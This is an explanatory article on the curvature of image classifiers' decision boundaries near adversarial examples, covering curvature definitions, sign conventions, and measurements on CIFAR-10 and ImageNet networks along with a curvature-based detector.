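# The curvature of decision boundaries near adversarial examples

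## Classifiers, decision boundaries and adversarial examples

The decision boundary of an image classifier is the surface that separates images it labels differently. For neural networks, ordinary photographs lie very close to this surface. A change too faint for a person to see can move a photograph across it, and the network then gives a wrong label, often with high confidence. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. Measurements published in 2017 and 2018 found that the piece of boundary nearest an ordinary photograph bends away from the photograph on average.

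### Images as points, labels as regions

A digital image is a list of numbers. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, have 32 by 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value for each, which makes 3,072 numbers. If each number is a coordinate, the picture is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, called the input space. Networks for ImageNet, a much larger collection, commonly take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so their input space has 150,528 dimensions. The distance between two images is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate.

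A classifier with L classes computes L scores for an input x, written f₁(x) to f_L(x), and labels x with the class that has the highest score. Many networks convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't change the labels or the decision boundaries. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review of the geometry of adversarial examples, describes softmax in detail.

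All the inputs that receive label i make up the class region of i. The regions together fill the input space, because a classifier of this kind has no way to abstain and even a picture of pure static gets a label. For two neighbouring classes i and j, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, define the boundary through the difference of the scores, F(z) = fᵢ(z) − fⱼ(z). The boundary is the set of points z where F(z) = 0. On one side F is positive and class i wins; on the other it is negative and class j wins. A single equation removes a single degree of freedom, so in the input space of CIFAR-10 the boundary is a surface of 3,071 dimensions. (Where some third class outscores both i and j, a tie between them has no effect on the label. The part that counts is the part where i and j tie for first place.)

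In CaffeNet, an ImageNet network, the images given the same label appear to form one connected region rather than thousands of small islands around the training images. Fawzi and colleagues tested this by looking for a path between two points with the same label that never leaves the region. They tried 1,000 pairs of photographs, 1,000 pairs in which the second image showed something else but was altered to receive the same label as the first, and 1,000 pairs in which the second was altered noise. They found a path every time, and on average it was only about one part in ten thousand longer than the straight line. They checked the paths at finely spaced sample points, which gives strong evidence of connection but not proof. The regions are not convex, because a straight line between two points in a region sometimes leaves it. A random blend of two images from one region stayed in that region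 about 80 per cent of the time, and blends of more images stayed less often.

### The nearest boundary point

For an input x, let r(x) be the perturbation of smallest Euclidean length that changes the label. Then x + r(x) is the boundary point nearest to x, and ‖r(x)‖ is the distance from x to the boundary.

When the boundary is flat, r(x) has an explicit formula. Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a fixed list of weights and b is a constant. Then r(x) = −f(x)w/‖w‖². This step is parallel to w, so it meets the boundary f(x) = 0 at a right angle, and its length is |f(x)|/‖w‖.

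The smallest perturbation r(x) is perpendicular to the boundary even when the boundary is curved. A ball centred on x with radius ‖r(x)‖ touches the boundary at x + r(x). No part of the boundary lies inside the ball, because x + r(x) is the boundary point nearest to x. The ball and the boundary therefore share a tangent plane at x + r(x), and r(x), as a radius of the ball, is perpendicular to that plane. Calculus gives the same result. To minimise ‖r‖² subject to F(x + r) = 0, r must be a multiple of the gradient of F at x + r, and this gradient is perpendicular to the boundary because F is constant there.

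Both versions assume that the boundary has no crease at the point of contact. Many modern networks are piecewise linear, so their boundaries consist of flat facets that join at creases. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that a smooth function approximates such a network well at a scale slightly coarser than the facets, and it makes sense to speak of a right angle or of curvature at that scale.

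No formula exists for r(x) in a deep network, so researchers search for it. The algorithm in *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) replaces the scores near the current point with linear approximations, steps to the nearest of the resulting flat boundaries, and repeats until the label changes. It then stretches the perturbation by 2 per cent to make sure that the point crosses the boundary. The algorithm is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the true minimum, so the boundary point it finds is very near but may not be the nearest.

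The perturbations it finds are small. On CIFAR-10, their average length was 2.3 per cent of the image's length for a design called Network in Network and 3.0 per cent for a LeNet. For GoogLeNet, a larger network trained on ImageNet, the average was 0.19 per cent. Researchers later measured the boundary curvature of the Network in Network and LeNet designs.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

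Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that tiny perturbations to an image could change the label a deep network gave it, and they named the perturbed images adversarial examples. They took an image and a chosen wrong label, then used an optimisation routine to look for the smallest change that would produce that label while keeping every pixel in its permitted range. They altered photographs of various things that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, had labelled correctly, and the network then labelled them "ostrich" even though they looked the same as before.

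In their experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, small crafted changes caused far more errors than much larger random noise. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. Crafted changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 per pixel, about sixteen times larger, left the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified 51 per cent of them correctly. Other networks also misclassified many of the crafted images, including some networks trained on entirely different examples, so the position of the boundary could not be just an accident of one training run.

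The broader idea predates deep learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace it to work on spam filters in 2004, when researchers got messages past linear classifiers by changing a few well-chosen words. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper posted online four years later, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) independently used gradients to find evasive inputs for neural networks and for support vector machines, an earlier family of classifiers. The deep network results surprised people because the changes were invisible and the networks were otherwise so accurate.

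Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that high-dimensional inputs are enough to produce adversarial examples, even with a flat boundary. Suppose a linear score w·x has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m. Raising each input by ε where its weight is positive and lowering it by ε where its weight is negative increases the score by εmn. This increase grows in proportion to n, even though no input changes by more than ε. They changed GoogLeNet's label for an ImageNet photograph with an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

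Adversarial examples remain an open problem. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports a standard network that correctly labels 94.78 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, but 0 per cent when an attack can change each pixel by up to 8/255. Such tests set a maximum size for the perturbation and look for any perturbation within that limit that causes an error. They usually measure size by the largest change to any single pixel. The perturbation r(x) has no preset limit and is measured by Euclidean length, so it is more natural for studying the shape of the boundary.

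### Random noise in many dimensions

Two facts about Gaussian noise in high-dimensional space explain much of the gap between crafted changes and noise. Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every coordinate, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

The length of such noise is almost constant. Its squared length is the sum of d squared components, each averaging σ², so it averages dσ². The components fluctuate independently and their fluctuations largely cancel, so the length is close to σ√d. Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, proves for σ = 1 that the expected length is within 1/√d of √d and that the variance of the length is at most 2 for any d. When he drew 100 random points in 10,000 dimensions, their average length was 100.03. In the input space of CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 5.5, and nearly every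 draw falls within 4 per cent of that.

Short noise vectors are rare, even though a bell curve is highest at zero, because high-dimensional space has hardly any room near zero. In the textbook *High-Dimensional Probability*, Vershynin (2025) has readers prove that more than 99 per cent of the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions lies within 5/n of its surface.

The noise is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, so very little of its length lies along that direction. Wegner computes that the component of the noise along a fixed unit vector u has mean zero and standard deviation σ, whatever the dimension. The noise as a whole has length σ√d, so the cosine of its angle with u is typically about 1/√d in size. For CIFAR-10 that is 0.018, which puts the angle about one degree away from perpendicular.

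Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance ‖r(x)‖. A unit step in a random direction typically brings the point only about 1/√d closer to the boundary, so a random perturbation must be about √d times as long as the smallest one that reaches it. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this for linear classifiers, up to constant factors and with high probability, and extended it to boundaries with small enough curvature. The factor √d is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 28 for MNIST. This roughly fits the MNIST result, where noise sixteen times as long as the adversarial perturbations left half of the labels unchanged.

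An attacker can do much better than random noise without searching every dimension. If the attacker searches only a random subspace of m dimensions, then by the theorem the smallest perturbation that works has length about √(d/m) times ‖r(x)‖. With a hundredth of the dimensions, this is ten times the minimum for the full space, which may still be invisible in a large photograph.

### Feature space and the last layer

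A deep network computes its scores in layers, each of which transforms the output of earlier ones. The values just before the final layer, written φ(x), are the coordinates of a point in the feature space. Szegedy and colleagues found that images which score highly along a random direction in such a space tend to share some visible trait, just as images that strongly activate a single unit do. They concluded that the space as a whole carries the meaning more than its individual coordinates do.

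In the standard design, the final layer is linear. The score of class k is fₖ(x) = wₖ·φ(x) + bₖ, where wₖ is a weight vector and bₖ is a constant. Classes i and j tie where (wᵢ − wⱼ)·φ(x) + bᵢ − bⱼ = 0, which defines a flat surface in feature space. Each class region in that space is an intersection of half-spaces, one for each other class, so it is a convex polyhedron, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note for linear classifiers in general.

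The boundary in input space is the set of images that the earlier layers map onto one of these flat surfaces, so any curvature it has comes from those layers. They also stretch some directions and shrink others, so a small step between two images can become a large one between their features, and the boundary point nearest to φ(x) in feature space need not correspond to x + r(x).

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues stress that the ease of changing an input's label depends on its distance to the boundary, and a flat boundary can be as close as a curved one. Curvature alone therefore doesn't determine how vulnerable an input is, but it does affect what happens away from the shortest path. Noise strong enough to threaten a label moves the image mostly parallel to the nearest piece of boundary, and many times farther than ‖r(x)‖. Over that distance, even a slight bend matters. Such movement leads into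 the boundary if it bends around the image, and leaves more room if it bends away. We therefore need to know which way the boundary bends where it comes closest to an ordinary image, and whether that bend is related to why the boundary is so close.

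## How the curvature of a boundary is defined and what its sign means

A piece of boundary that bends around an image on one side bends away from an image on the other, so a statement about curvature needs to specify which side it is viewed from as well as the amount. The amount is easier to define, starting with a circle.

### From the circle to normal, principal and mean curvature

A circle of radius R has curvature 1/R, so a small circle curves sharply and a very large one is almost straight. The curvature of any other smooth curve at a point is one over the radius of the circle that fits the curve most closely there. A straight line has zero curvature. Curvature also measures how fast a curve moves away from its tangent line. After a short distance t along the tangent, the gap between the line and the curve is about κt²/2, where κ (kappa) is the curvature. For a circle of radius 100,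 the gap is about half a unit after ten units along the tangent.

A surface can bend by different amounts in different directions. A pipe of radius R, for example, has curvature 1/R around its circumference and zero curvature along its length. Normal curvature measures the bending in a single direction. Let z be a point on the boundary and v a direction tangent to the boundary at z. The plane containing v and the normal at z (the direction perpendicular to the boundary) intersects the boundary in a curve, and the normal curvature κ(z, v) is the curvature of that curve at z. If z is the boundary point nearest to an image x, the normal lies along the line from x to z.

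On a boundary in d dimensions, the first principal direction is the tangent direction with the largest normal curvature. The next has the largest normal curvature among the tangent directions perpendicular to the first, and so on until there are d − 1 directions. The normal curvatures in these directions are the principal curvatures. The boundary of a CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,071 of them at each point. The normal curvature in any other tangent direction is a weighted average of the principal curvatures. On a pipe of radius R, for example, the curvature is 1/R around the pipe and 0 along it, so the direction halfway between has curvature 1/(2R). The mean curvature is the plain average of the principal curvatures.

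This average can be close to zero even where the boundary bends strongly, because principal curvatures can have opposite signs at the same point. On a mountain pass, for example, the ground rises along the ridge and falls away across it. Suppose that 3,000 of the 3,071 principal curvatures are zero, 20 are +1 and 51 are −1. The mean is then about −0.01, although the boundary bends strongly one way in 51 directions and the opposite way in 20. The region on the far side is locally convex only if none of the principal curvatures is positive, so a negative mean does not guarantee local convexity.

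Mean curvature is still the natural quantity for random noise, because a random direction samples all the principal directions evenly. A rough calculation shows that even a small mean curvature can matter. Suppose noise moves an image x a distance of √d·‖r(x)‖, nearly all of it parallel to the boundary. By the κt²/2 rule, the bend changes the gap between image and boundary by an average of d‖r(x)‖²/2 times the mean curvature. The gap was initially ‖r(x)‖, so a mean curvature of size 2/(d‖r(x)‖) would close or double it, depending on the sign. For CIFAR-10, this is the curvature of a sphere whose radius is 1,536 times the distance from the image to the boundary.

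The theorem on random noise by Fawzi and colleagues has a condition on the same scale: the curvature times ‖r(x)‖ must be at most a small fraction of 1/d. They define curvature differently there. At each boundary point, they take the largest ball in each of the two regions that touches the boundary there and stays entirely within its region. The curvature is one over the smallest radius of any of these balls along the whole boundary. For a sphere this again gives 1/R. But their quantity is never negative, so it limits how much the boundary bends without showing which way.

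### The formula for a classifier

A classifier's boundary comes as an equation, F(z) = 0, where F is the difference between two class scores. Goldman (2005), in *Curvature formulas for implicit curves and surfaces*, derives curvature formulas for curves and surfaces defined in this way and extends some of them to higher dimensions. Fawzi and colleagues use this one for the normal curvature of a network's boundary:

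κ(z, v) = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇F(z)‖)

The gradient ∇F(z) is the list of first derivatives of F at z, one for each input number. It is perpendicular to the boundary, and its length ‖∇F(z)‖ is the rate at which F changes per unit distance in that direction. H is the Hessian of F at z, a d-by-d table of second derivatives. The entry in row a and column b is the rate at which the derivative with respect to input a changes as input b increases. The product vᵀHv is the sum of all the entries of H, each multiplied by the components of v for its row and column. If v has length 1, this is the second derivative of F along the straight line through z in the direction v.

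Dividing by ‖v‖² makes κ independent of the length of v, and dividing by ‖∇F(z)‖ makes it independent of the scale of the scores, neither of which affects the boundary's shape. For example, multiplying all of a network's scores by ten leaves the boundary where it was and makes both H and ∇F ten times larger, so κ doesn't change.

To see why the formula works, consider a small step of length t from z in a tangent direction v of length 1. The gradient is perpendicular to v, so F has no first-order change and its value becomes about t²vᵀHv/2. Along the normal, F changes at the rate ‖∇F(z)‖, so returning to the boundary, where F is zero, takes a move of t²vᵀHv/(2‖∇F(z)‖). This equals κt²/2, the gap between a curve and its tangent. If κ is positive, F is positive after the first step, so the move back is towards lower values of F, and the boundary curves towards the side where F is negative.

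The principal curvatures are the eigenvalues of PHP/‖∇F(z)‖ that belong to tangent directions, where P is the projection that removes any component along the normal. For an ImageNet network, H has more than 22 billion entries, so computing every principal curvature is impractical. Researchers instead compute the product Hv for one direction v at a time, by comparing the gradients at two nearby points. The mean curvature is the average of κ(z, v) over random tangent directions, so researchers can estimate it from a sample of directions.

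Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, point out that the exact curvature of a piecewise linear boundary is everywhere zero or undefined. Comparing gradients at two points gives the curvature of a smooth approximation to the boundary. The result can depend on how far apart the points are, since two points on the same facet would give a curvature of zero.

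Jetley and colleagues also use "principal" more loosely. They average the Hessians from many images and find the eigenvectors of the average, without projecting out the normals. The resulting curvatures describe what many boundary points have in common and need not match the principal curvatures at any one of them.

### The sign depends on the order of subtraction

The simplest check of the formula is a sphere. Let F(y) = ‖y‖² − R², which is zero on the sphere of radius R around the origin, negative inside and positive outside. Its gradient is 2y, which has length 2R on the sphere. Its Hessian H has 2s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so vᵀHv = 2‖v‖². The formula therefore gives κ = 2/(2R) = 1/R in every direction.

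Reversing the order of subtraction in F gives −F = R² − ‖y‖², which is zero on the same sphere. The gradient has the same length as before, but the Hessian changes sign, so the formula gives −1/R instead of 1/R.

For a classifier, F can be either fᵢ − fⱼ or fⱼ − fᵢ. From here on, positive curvature means that the boundary bends around the point from which it is viewed, and negative curvature means that it bends away. The formula gives these signs only if F is negative at that point, so F must be the other class's score minus the score of the point's own class.

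*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) uses the same convention. It depicts a positively curved section as one that lies inside a disc of radius 1/κ on the image's side. Jetley and colleagues also subtract the score of the image's current class from the score of the class they are moving towards.

Sign conventions vary. *Differential geometry of implicit functions* defines principal curvatures with an extra minus sign, so for F(y) = ‖y‖² − R² the sphere has curvature −1/R. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld, 2025) studies people who change their own details to get a favourable decision, such as a loan. It defines curvature as positive where the region of favourable decisions is locally convex, regardless of which side of the boundary a person is on. A refused applicant is outside that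 region, so positive curvature means that the boundary bends away from the applicant.

Papers that measured the curvature of image networks are sometimes unclear or inconsistent about its sign. Fawzi and colleagues state in a footnote that the data point x determines the sign, but their general definition, F = fᵢ − fⱼ, doesn't specify which class is the image's own. An earlier version of the study, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017), includes an algorithm that subtracts the score of the image's own class from the scores of the others, which agrees with the footnote. Its text describes the mean curvature near natural images as negative, but one of its tables reverses the signs. Using fᵢ − fⱼ with i as the image's own class would produce this reversal. The table is almost certainly wrong, since the text, the algorithm and the footnote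 agree.

### One boundary between two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built an artificial classification problem in which the correct boundary has a simple shape. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1, and the other lies on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The boundary with the widest margin is a third sphere between them, of radius 1.15, which is 0.15 away from every data point.

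For a point in the inner class, the outer score minus the inner score must be positive outside the boundary. The function ‖y‖² − 1.15² meets this condition, and it is zero on a sphere of radius 1.15. Every principal curvature of this boundary is therefore 1/1.15, or about +0.87, and so is the mean curvature. The positive sign is correct because the boundary surrounds the inner class.

For a point of the outer class, the order of subtraction reverses and the curvature is −0.87. The boundary bends away from the point, as the wall of a round tower does from someone standing outside. The distance to the nearest boundary point is the same as for the inner class, and the sphere is just as round, so the sign does not depend on how close the boundary is.

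This spherical boundary can't be negatively curved for both classes. In the measurements on image networks, however, the boundary nearest to nearly every image had negative mean curvature, whatever the image's class. The boundary of such a network must therefore bend one way near some images and the other way near others.

### What "negative near adversarial examples" means

The sign of a boundary's curvature depends on the side from which you view it. Near an adversarial example, the same patch of boundary is negatively curved as seen from the natural image and positively curved as seen from the adversarial example. The most common confusion in this subject comes from the phrase "the boundary is negatively curved near adversarial examples", which doesn't specify the side.

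If a photograph x has label i and its nearest boundary point z is at distance 1, DeepFool's small overshoot puts the adversarial example, which has label j, on the same line at distance 1.02 from x. The adversarial example's nearest boundary point is z or very close to z, so the two images are on opposite sides of the same patch of the boundary. "Other minus own" is fⱼ − fᵢ for the photograph and fᵢ − fⱼ for the adversarial example. The Hessian and every principal curvature therefore change sign, as they do between the two classes of spheres.

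If the patch of boundary bends away from the photograph in every direction, the region of the wrong label bulges towards the photograph, and the adversarial example sits just inside the tip of the bulge. For real networks, this describes the boundary only on average, because it may bend the other way in some directions.

Fawzi and colleagues report this pair of signs, with a negative mean curvature near natural images and a positive one near images they had perturbed. The reversal depends on the adversarial example lying just across the boundary. If an attacker pushes the image much further, a different part of the boundary may be closest to it, and the curvature there may be unrelated to that of the first part.

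*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) conjectures that adversarial examples lie near regions surrounded by "negatively curved structures", but it doesn't specify which side of the boundary the sign is defined from. Elsewhere, it places adversarial examples inside cones or highly curved regions of the adversarial class, with natural images outside. The walls of a cone bend around a point inside it and away from a point outside it, so "negatively" fits the view from the natural images. The conjecture therefore doesn't contradict the positive curvature that Fawzi and colleagues found from the adversarial side.

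### Loss curvature and the curvature of the data

Curvature can also mean the second derivative of the training loss with respect to the input. The loss is the quantity that training reduces. The usual choice for classifiers, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. With two classes, and with F as the wrong class's score minus the correct one's, the loss is log(1 + e^F). Differentiating it twice gives the Hessian of the loss:

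pH + p(1 − p)∇F∇Fᵀ

Here p is the probability of the wrong class, and H is again the Hessian of F. On the boundary, p = ½. A unit tangent vector v is perpendicular to the gradient, so the second term vanishes, leaving ½‖∇F(z)‖κ(z, v). The two kinds of curvature therefore have the same sign along the boundary, seen from the correct class.

In other directions and at other places, the curvature of the loss and the curvature of the boundary differ. In the direction perpendicular to the boundary, the second term adds ‖∇F‖²/4 to the curvature of the loss, so even a linear classifier, whose boundary is flat, has a curved loss. Multiplying that classifier's scores by ten makes the loss curvature at the boundary a hundred times as large without moving the boundary. Deep inside the correct region, p is close to zero, so the loss is nearly flat whatever the shape of the boundary.

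The sphere of radius 1.15 shows both effects. When the score difference is ‖y‖² − 1.15² and the correct label is "outer", the second derivative of the loss at the boundary is −1 in every tangent direction and about +0.32 perpendicular to the boundary. The boundary's curvature is −0.87 in every tangent direction and is undefined in the perpendicular direction.

The data can also be curved. In the problem of Gilmer and colleagues, each class lies on a sphere. Seen from the centre, the inner sphere has curvature 1 and the outer one 1/1.3, or 0.77. The boundary's curvature, 0.87, lies between them because the three spheres are parallel. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld give the general rule for parallel surfaces: pushing a surface outwards by a distance α changes each curvature κ to κ/(1 + ακ). Pushing the inner sphere outwards by 0.15 gives the boundary's curvature of 0.87, and pushing it by 0.3 gives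 the outer sphere's 0.77.

A trained network's boundary need not run parallel to the data. Any closed surface that surrounds the inner sphere and stays inside the outer one separates the classes without error, even if it is crumpled and bends away from the inner class in many places. The boundary between two sheets of data can likewise be flat when the sheets are curved, or wavy when they are flat.

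## The measurements that found negative curvature

By 2017, the indirect evidence about how a trained network's decision boundary curves was mixed, and theory offered little help, so the curvature had to be measured. Networks tolerate random noise about as well as linear classifiers do, which suggests a nearly flat boundary. But researchers had also found universal perturbations, which are single fixed changes that alter the label of most images, and the geometric explanation for these relied on strong curvature. Moosavi Dezfooli (2019), in *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks*, calls this conflict a "seeming paradox". Poole and colleagues had shown in 2016 that the largest principal curvatures grow exponentially with depth in networks with random weights, but their result covers only the most curved directions in untrained networks.

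Fawzi and colleagues measured the curvature of trained networks' decision boundaries in every direction. They posted the results in 2017 and published a revised version at a computer vision conference in 2018.

### The profile of principal curvatures

The measurements covered two networks on CIFAR-10, LeNet and Network in Network (NiN). LeNet is small, with two convolutional layers, which apply the same filters at every position in the image, followed by three fully connected layers. The LeNet in Moosavi Dezfooli's thesis labels 78.4 per cent of test images correctly. NiN is a deeper convolutional network.

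They picked 1,000 validation images at random. For each image x, they searched for the nearest boundary point z = x + r(x) and computed the principal curvatures there. The Hessian of a CIFAR-10 network has about 9.4 million entries, which is small enough to make computing all 3,071 curvatures practical. They sorted the curvatures at each point from largest to smallest and plotted the average profile over the 1,000 images.

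For both networks, the large majority of the principal curvatures were close to zero. A few were clearly positive or clearly negative, and the profile was skewed toward negative values. The plot's vertical axis runs from −0.04 to 0.02.

A curvature of −0.04 corresponds to a circle of radius 25, measured in the units of the pixel values. Changing the pixel scale from 0–255 to 0–1 would multiply every curvature by 255, so only the signs of the curvatures can be compared between networks that scale their inputs differently.

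This profile resolves the paradox. A random direction mixes all the principal directions, nearly all of which are flat, so the boundary is almost flat along random noise. A chosen direction can line up with one of the few curved ones, and many images share some of these curved directions.

An average over 1,000 images could be negative because a minority of them have strongly negative curvature. To find out how common negative curvature is, Fawzi and colleagues therefore needed the sign of the mean curvature at each image. They also wanted a method that would work on ImageNet networks, where all the principal curvatures are infeasible to compute.

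### Estimating the mean from random directions

The mean curvature doesn't require the individual principal curvatures. Let G = PHP/‖∇F(z)‖, the matrix whose eigenvalues in the tangent directions are the principal curvatures κ₁ to κ_{d−1}. If v₁ to v_{d−1} are the principal directions, each of length 1, then for any vector v

vᵀGv = κ₁(v·v₁)² + κ₂(v·v₂)² + … + κ_{d−1}(v·v_{d−1})²

If v is drawn at random from all vectors of length 1, its squared components along d perpendicular directions add up to 1. All directions are equally likely, so each squared component averages 1/d, and the average of vᵀGv is the sum of the principal curvatures divided by d. Fawzi and colleagues divide by d − 1 instead, which would be exact if v came only from the tangent directions. For CIFAR-10 the difference is one part in 3,072, and it can't change the sign of the average.

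Each random direction costs two gradient computations. One removes the part of v along the normal, takes the gradient of F at z and again a short step h away along what remains, and divides the difference by h. This gives the product of the Hessian with the projected vector. Multiplying by the projected vector once more and dividing by ‖∇F(z)‖ gives vᵀGv. (The projection is P = I − nnᵀ, where n is the gradient scaled to length 1. The published formula has the unscaled gradient in place of n, so anyone who implements it needs to add the scaling.)

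A modest number of random directions is enough to establish the sign of the mean curvature when curvatures of one sign clearly outweigh those of the other. In the earlier example of a boundary with 20 principal curvatures of +1, 51 of −1 and 3,000 of zero, the estimate from a single random direction has a standard deviation of about 38 per cent of the true mean. Averaging 100 directions reduces this to about 4 per cent, which leaves little doubt about the sign. If the positive and negative curvatures nearly cancelled, establishing the sign would take many more directions.

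### The sign near natural and perturbed images

Fawzi and colleagues recorded the sign of the mean curvature for natural CIFAR-10 test images and for adversarial examples that they made from such images with DeepFool. With positive curvature meaning that the boundary bends around the image in question, the results were:

| Images and sign of mean curvature | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images with negative mean curvature | 97% | 94% |
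| Perturbed images with positive mean curvature | 96% | 93% |

The first row shows that on these two networks, the boundary bends away on average from nearly every natural image. The average profile's lean toward negative curvature therefore doesn't come from a few unusual images.

The second row largely follows from the first. Each DeepFool example faces practically the same patch of boundary as its original, but from the other side, where the sign of the curvature is reversed. If 97 per cent of natural images face a negatively curved patch, about 97 per cent of their adversarial examples should therefore face a positively curved one. The match confirms that the calculation is consistent.

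Moosavi Dezfooli explains in a footnote how the curvature can be negative near images of every class. Natural images are so sparse in the input space that two of them never lie exactly opposite each other across the boundary. Each is near its own patch of the boundary, so the boundary can bulge towards a cat in one place and towards a truck in another.

### The table with reversed signs

The table above corrects the signs, which are reversed in the 2017 preprint. In the first row of the preprint's table, 97 and 94 per cent of original samples have *positive* mean curvature, and in the second row, 96 and 93 per cent of perturbed samples have *negative* mean curvature. The text introducing the table gives the opposite signs and cites the table as support. Moosavi Dezfooli's thesis repeats the table's labels two years later, in a chapter based partly on the conference paper.

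The plotted profile agrees with the text, since its axis extends twice as far below zero as above it. The detection algorithm in the preprint is stronger evidence. For an image with current label k, it sets Fᵢ = fᵢ − fₖ for every other class i, so positive curvature means the boundary bends around the image. The algorithm averages vᵀGv over random directions and the other classes, and accepts the image as natural if the average is below a threshold. In the basic version the threshold is zero, so it classifies images with negative average curvature as natural.

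If the printed table were right under this convention, the algorithm with a threshold of zero would reject nearly all natural images and accept nearly all perturbed ones. The accuracy that Fawzi and colleagues report for it would be inexplicable. (The printed algorithm has a slip of its own. Both of its branches set the variable "perturbed" to false, although the second branch goes on to recover the original label and must mean true.)

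### The ImageNet detector

On ImageNet, Fawzi and colleagues used the algorithm to tell natural images from DeepFool examples for the networks CaffeNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-19. On GoogLeNet, it was more than 95 per cent accurate with the best threshold. It needed no retraining and no examples of attacks to learn from, and it did better than SafetyNet, a detector other researchers had recently proposed.

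The conference version cites this experiment as its evidence that the asymmetry extends to ImageNet. The evidence is less direct than the CIFAR-10 measurements, partly because the algorithm takes two shortcuts. It computes G at the image itself to avoid searching for the nearest boundary point, so it measures the curvature of the surface on which Fᵢ has the same value as at the image. That surface isn't the boundary, though it should resemble it if the image is close enough. The algorithm also averages over all 999 other classes, and the boundaries with most of them are much farther away than the nearest one.

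A detector with a freely chosen threshold can succeed whenever the two groups of images have different curvatures, even if both groups have the same sign. Only a threshold of zero tests the sign itself. The 95 per cent figure therefore shows that natural and perturbed images differ in curvature, but not how many natural ImageNet images have negative curvature.

In a further result, the algorithm does use a threshold of zero, and classifies an image as perturbed only if the overall average of vᵀGv is at or above it. It then predicts that the original label is the class i with the highest average, which is the class whose boundary bends most strongly around the image. This prediction was correct for 92 per cent of perturbed images on GoogLeNet, 88 per cent on CaffeNet and 74 per cent on VGG-19, so most of the perturbed images must have had an overall average of the expected sign. Since there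 were 999 classes to choose from, the high success rates also indicate that the boundary the image has just crossed is usually the one that bends most strongly.

A simpler way to repair the images would be to choose the class with the second-highest score, which would recover most labels without using curvature. The original class and the new one have equal top scores at the boundary, so the original class will usually rank second just past it. The method's recovery rates are therefore more useful as evidence about the boundary's shape than as a reason to repair images this way.

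When Fawzi and colleagues multiplied the GoogLeNet perturbations by two and by five, detection became less accurate each time. Doubling the perturbation puts the image about as far beyond the boundary as the original was in front of it, and a different part of the boundary, with a different curvature, may then be closer. The decline fits a local bulge near the natural image better than a bend that continues over long distances.

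The decline also makes the detector easy to avoid, because perturbations five times as long as DeepFool's average for GoogLeNet are still below 1 per cent of the image's length. Fawzi and colleagues suggest combining their detector with other detectors, which struggle most with the smallest perturbations. They tested their own only on attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

### Measuring curvature on a surface made of flat pieces

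All these measurements depend on second derivatives, which is a problem for piecewise linear networks because their Hessian is zero except at the creases. Such networks usually combine linear layers with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Jetley and colleagues note that their study and the ones it builds on work around the zero Hessian by comparing gradients a finite step apart.

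A polygon shows what such a comparison measures. Take a regular polygon with 1,000 sides drawn around a circle of radius 1. Each side is about 0.0063 long, and the outline turns by about 0.0063 radians at each corner. Suppose that someone measures the curvature as the change in direction over a step of length h, divided by h:

- With h = 0.0001, about 98 per cent of starting points give zero, because the whole step lies on one side. The rest cross a corner and give about 63.
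- With h = 0.1, every step crosses about 16 corners and gives a value close to 1, the curvature of the circle.
- With h = 3, a step goes nearly halfway round the polygon, and the result no longer describes any one place.

The average over all starting points is 1 even for the shortest step, since 63 times 1.6 per cent is about 1. A step that is too short therefore makes the measurement noisy without shifting its average. A step that is too long mixes in distant parts of the boundary. With a step between these lengths, the measurement describes the smooth shape that the flat pieces approximate.

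The 2017 preprint doesn't give the step length that Fawzi and colleagues used. Very short steps are unlikely to explain their result, because noise from occasional creases has no obvious reason to produce the same sign for 97 per cent of images. It is harder to rule out that the sign depends on scale. A boundary can bulge towards an image over a distance of one unit and still bend around it over a distance of fifty, like the wall of a barrel that has been dented inwards. The published signs apply to one scale, and repeating the test with several step lengths would show the range over which they hold.

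### Blends of images

Fawzi and colleagues showed that class regions are not convex by blending photographs. They drew the photographs for each blend from one class region and averaged them with random weights that add up to 1. This test needs no derivatives because it uses only the labels.

On ResNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-19 networks for ImageNet, about 80 per cent of blends of two images with the same label kept that label, while blends of five or more usually lost it. In one illustration, the straight line between two photographs with the same label passes through four other class regions.

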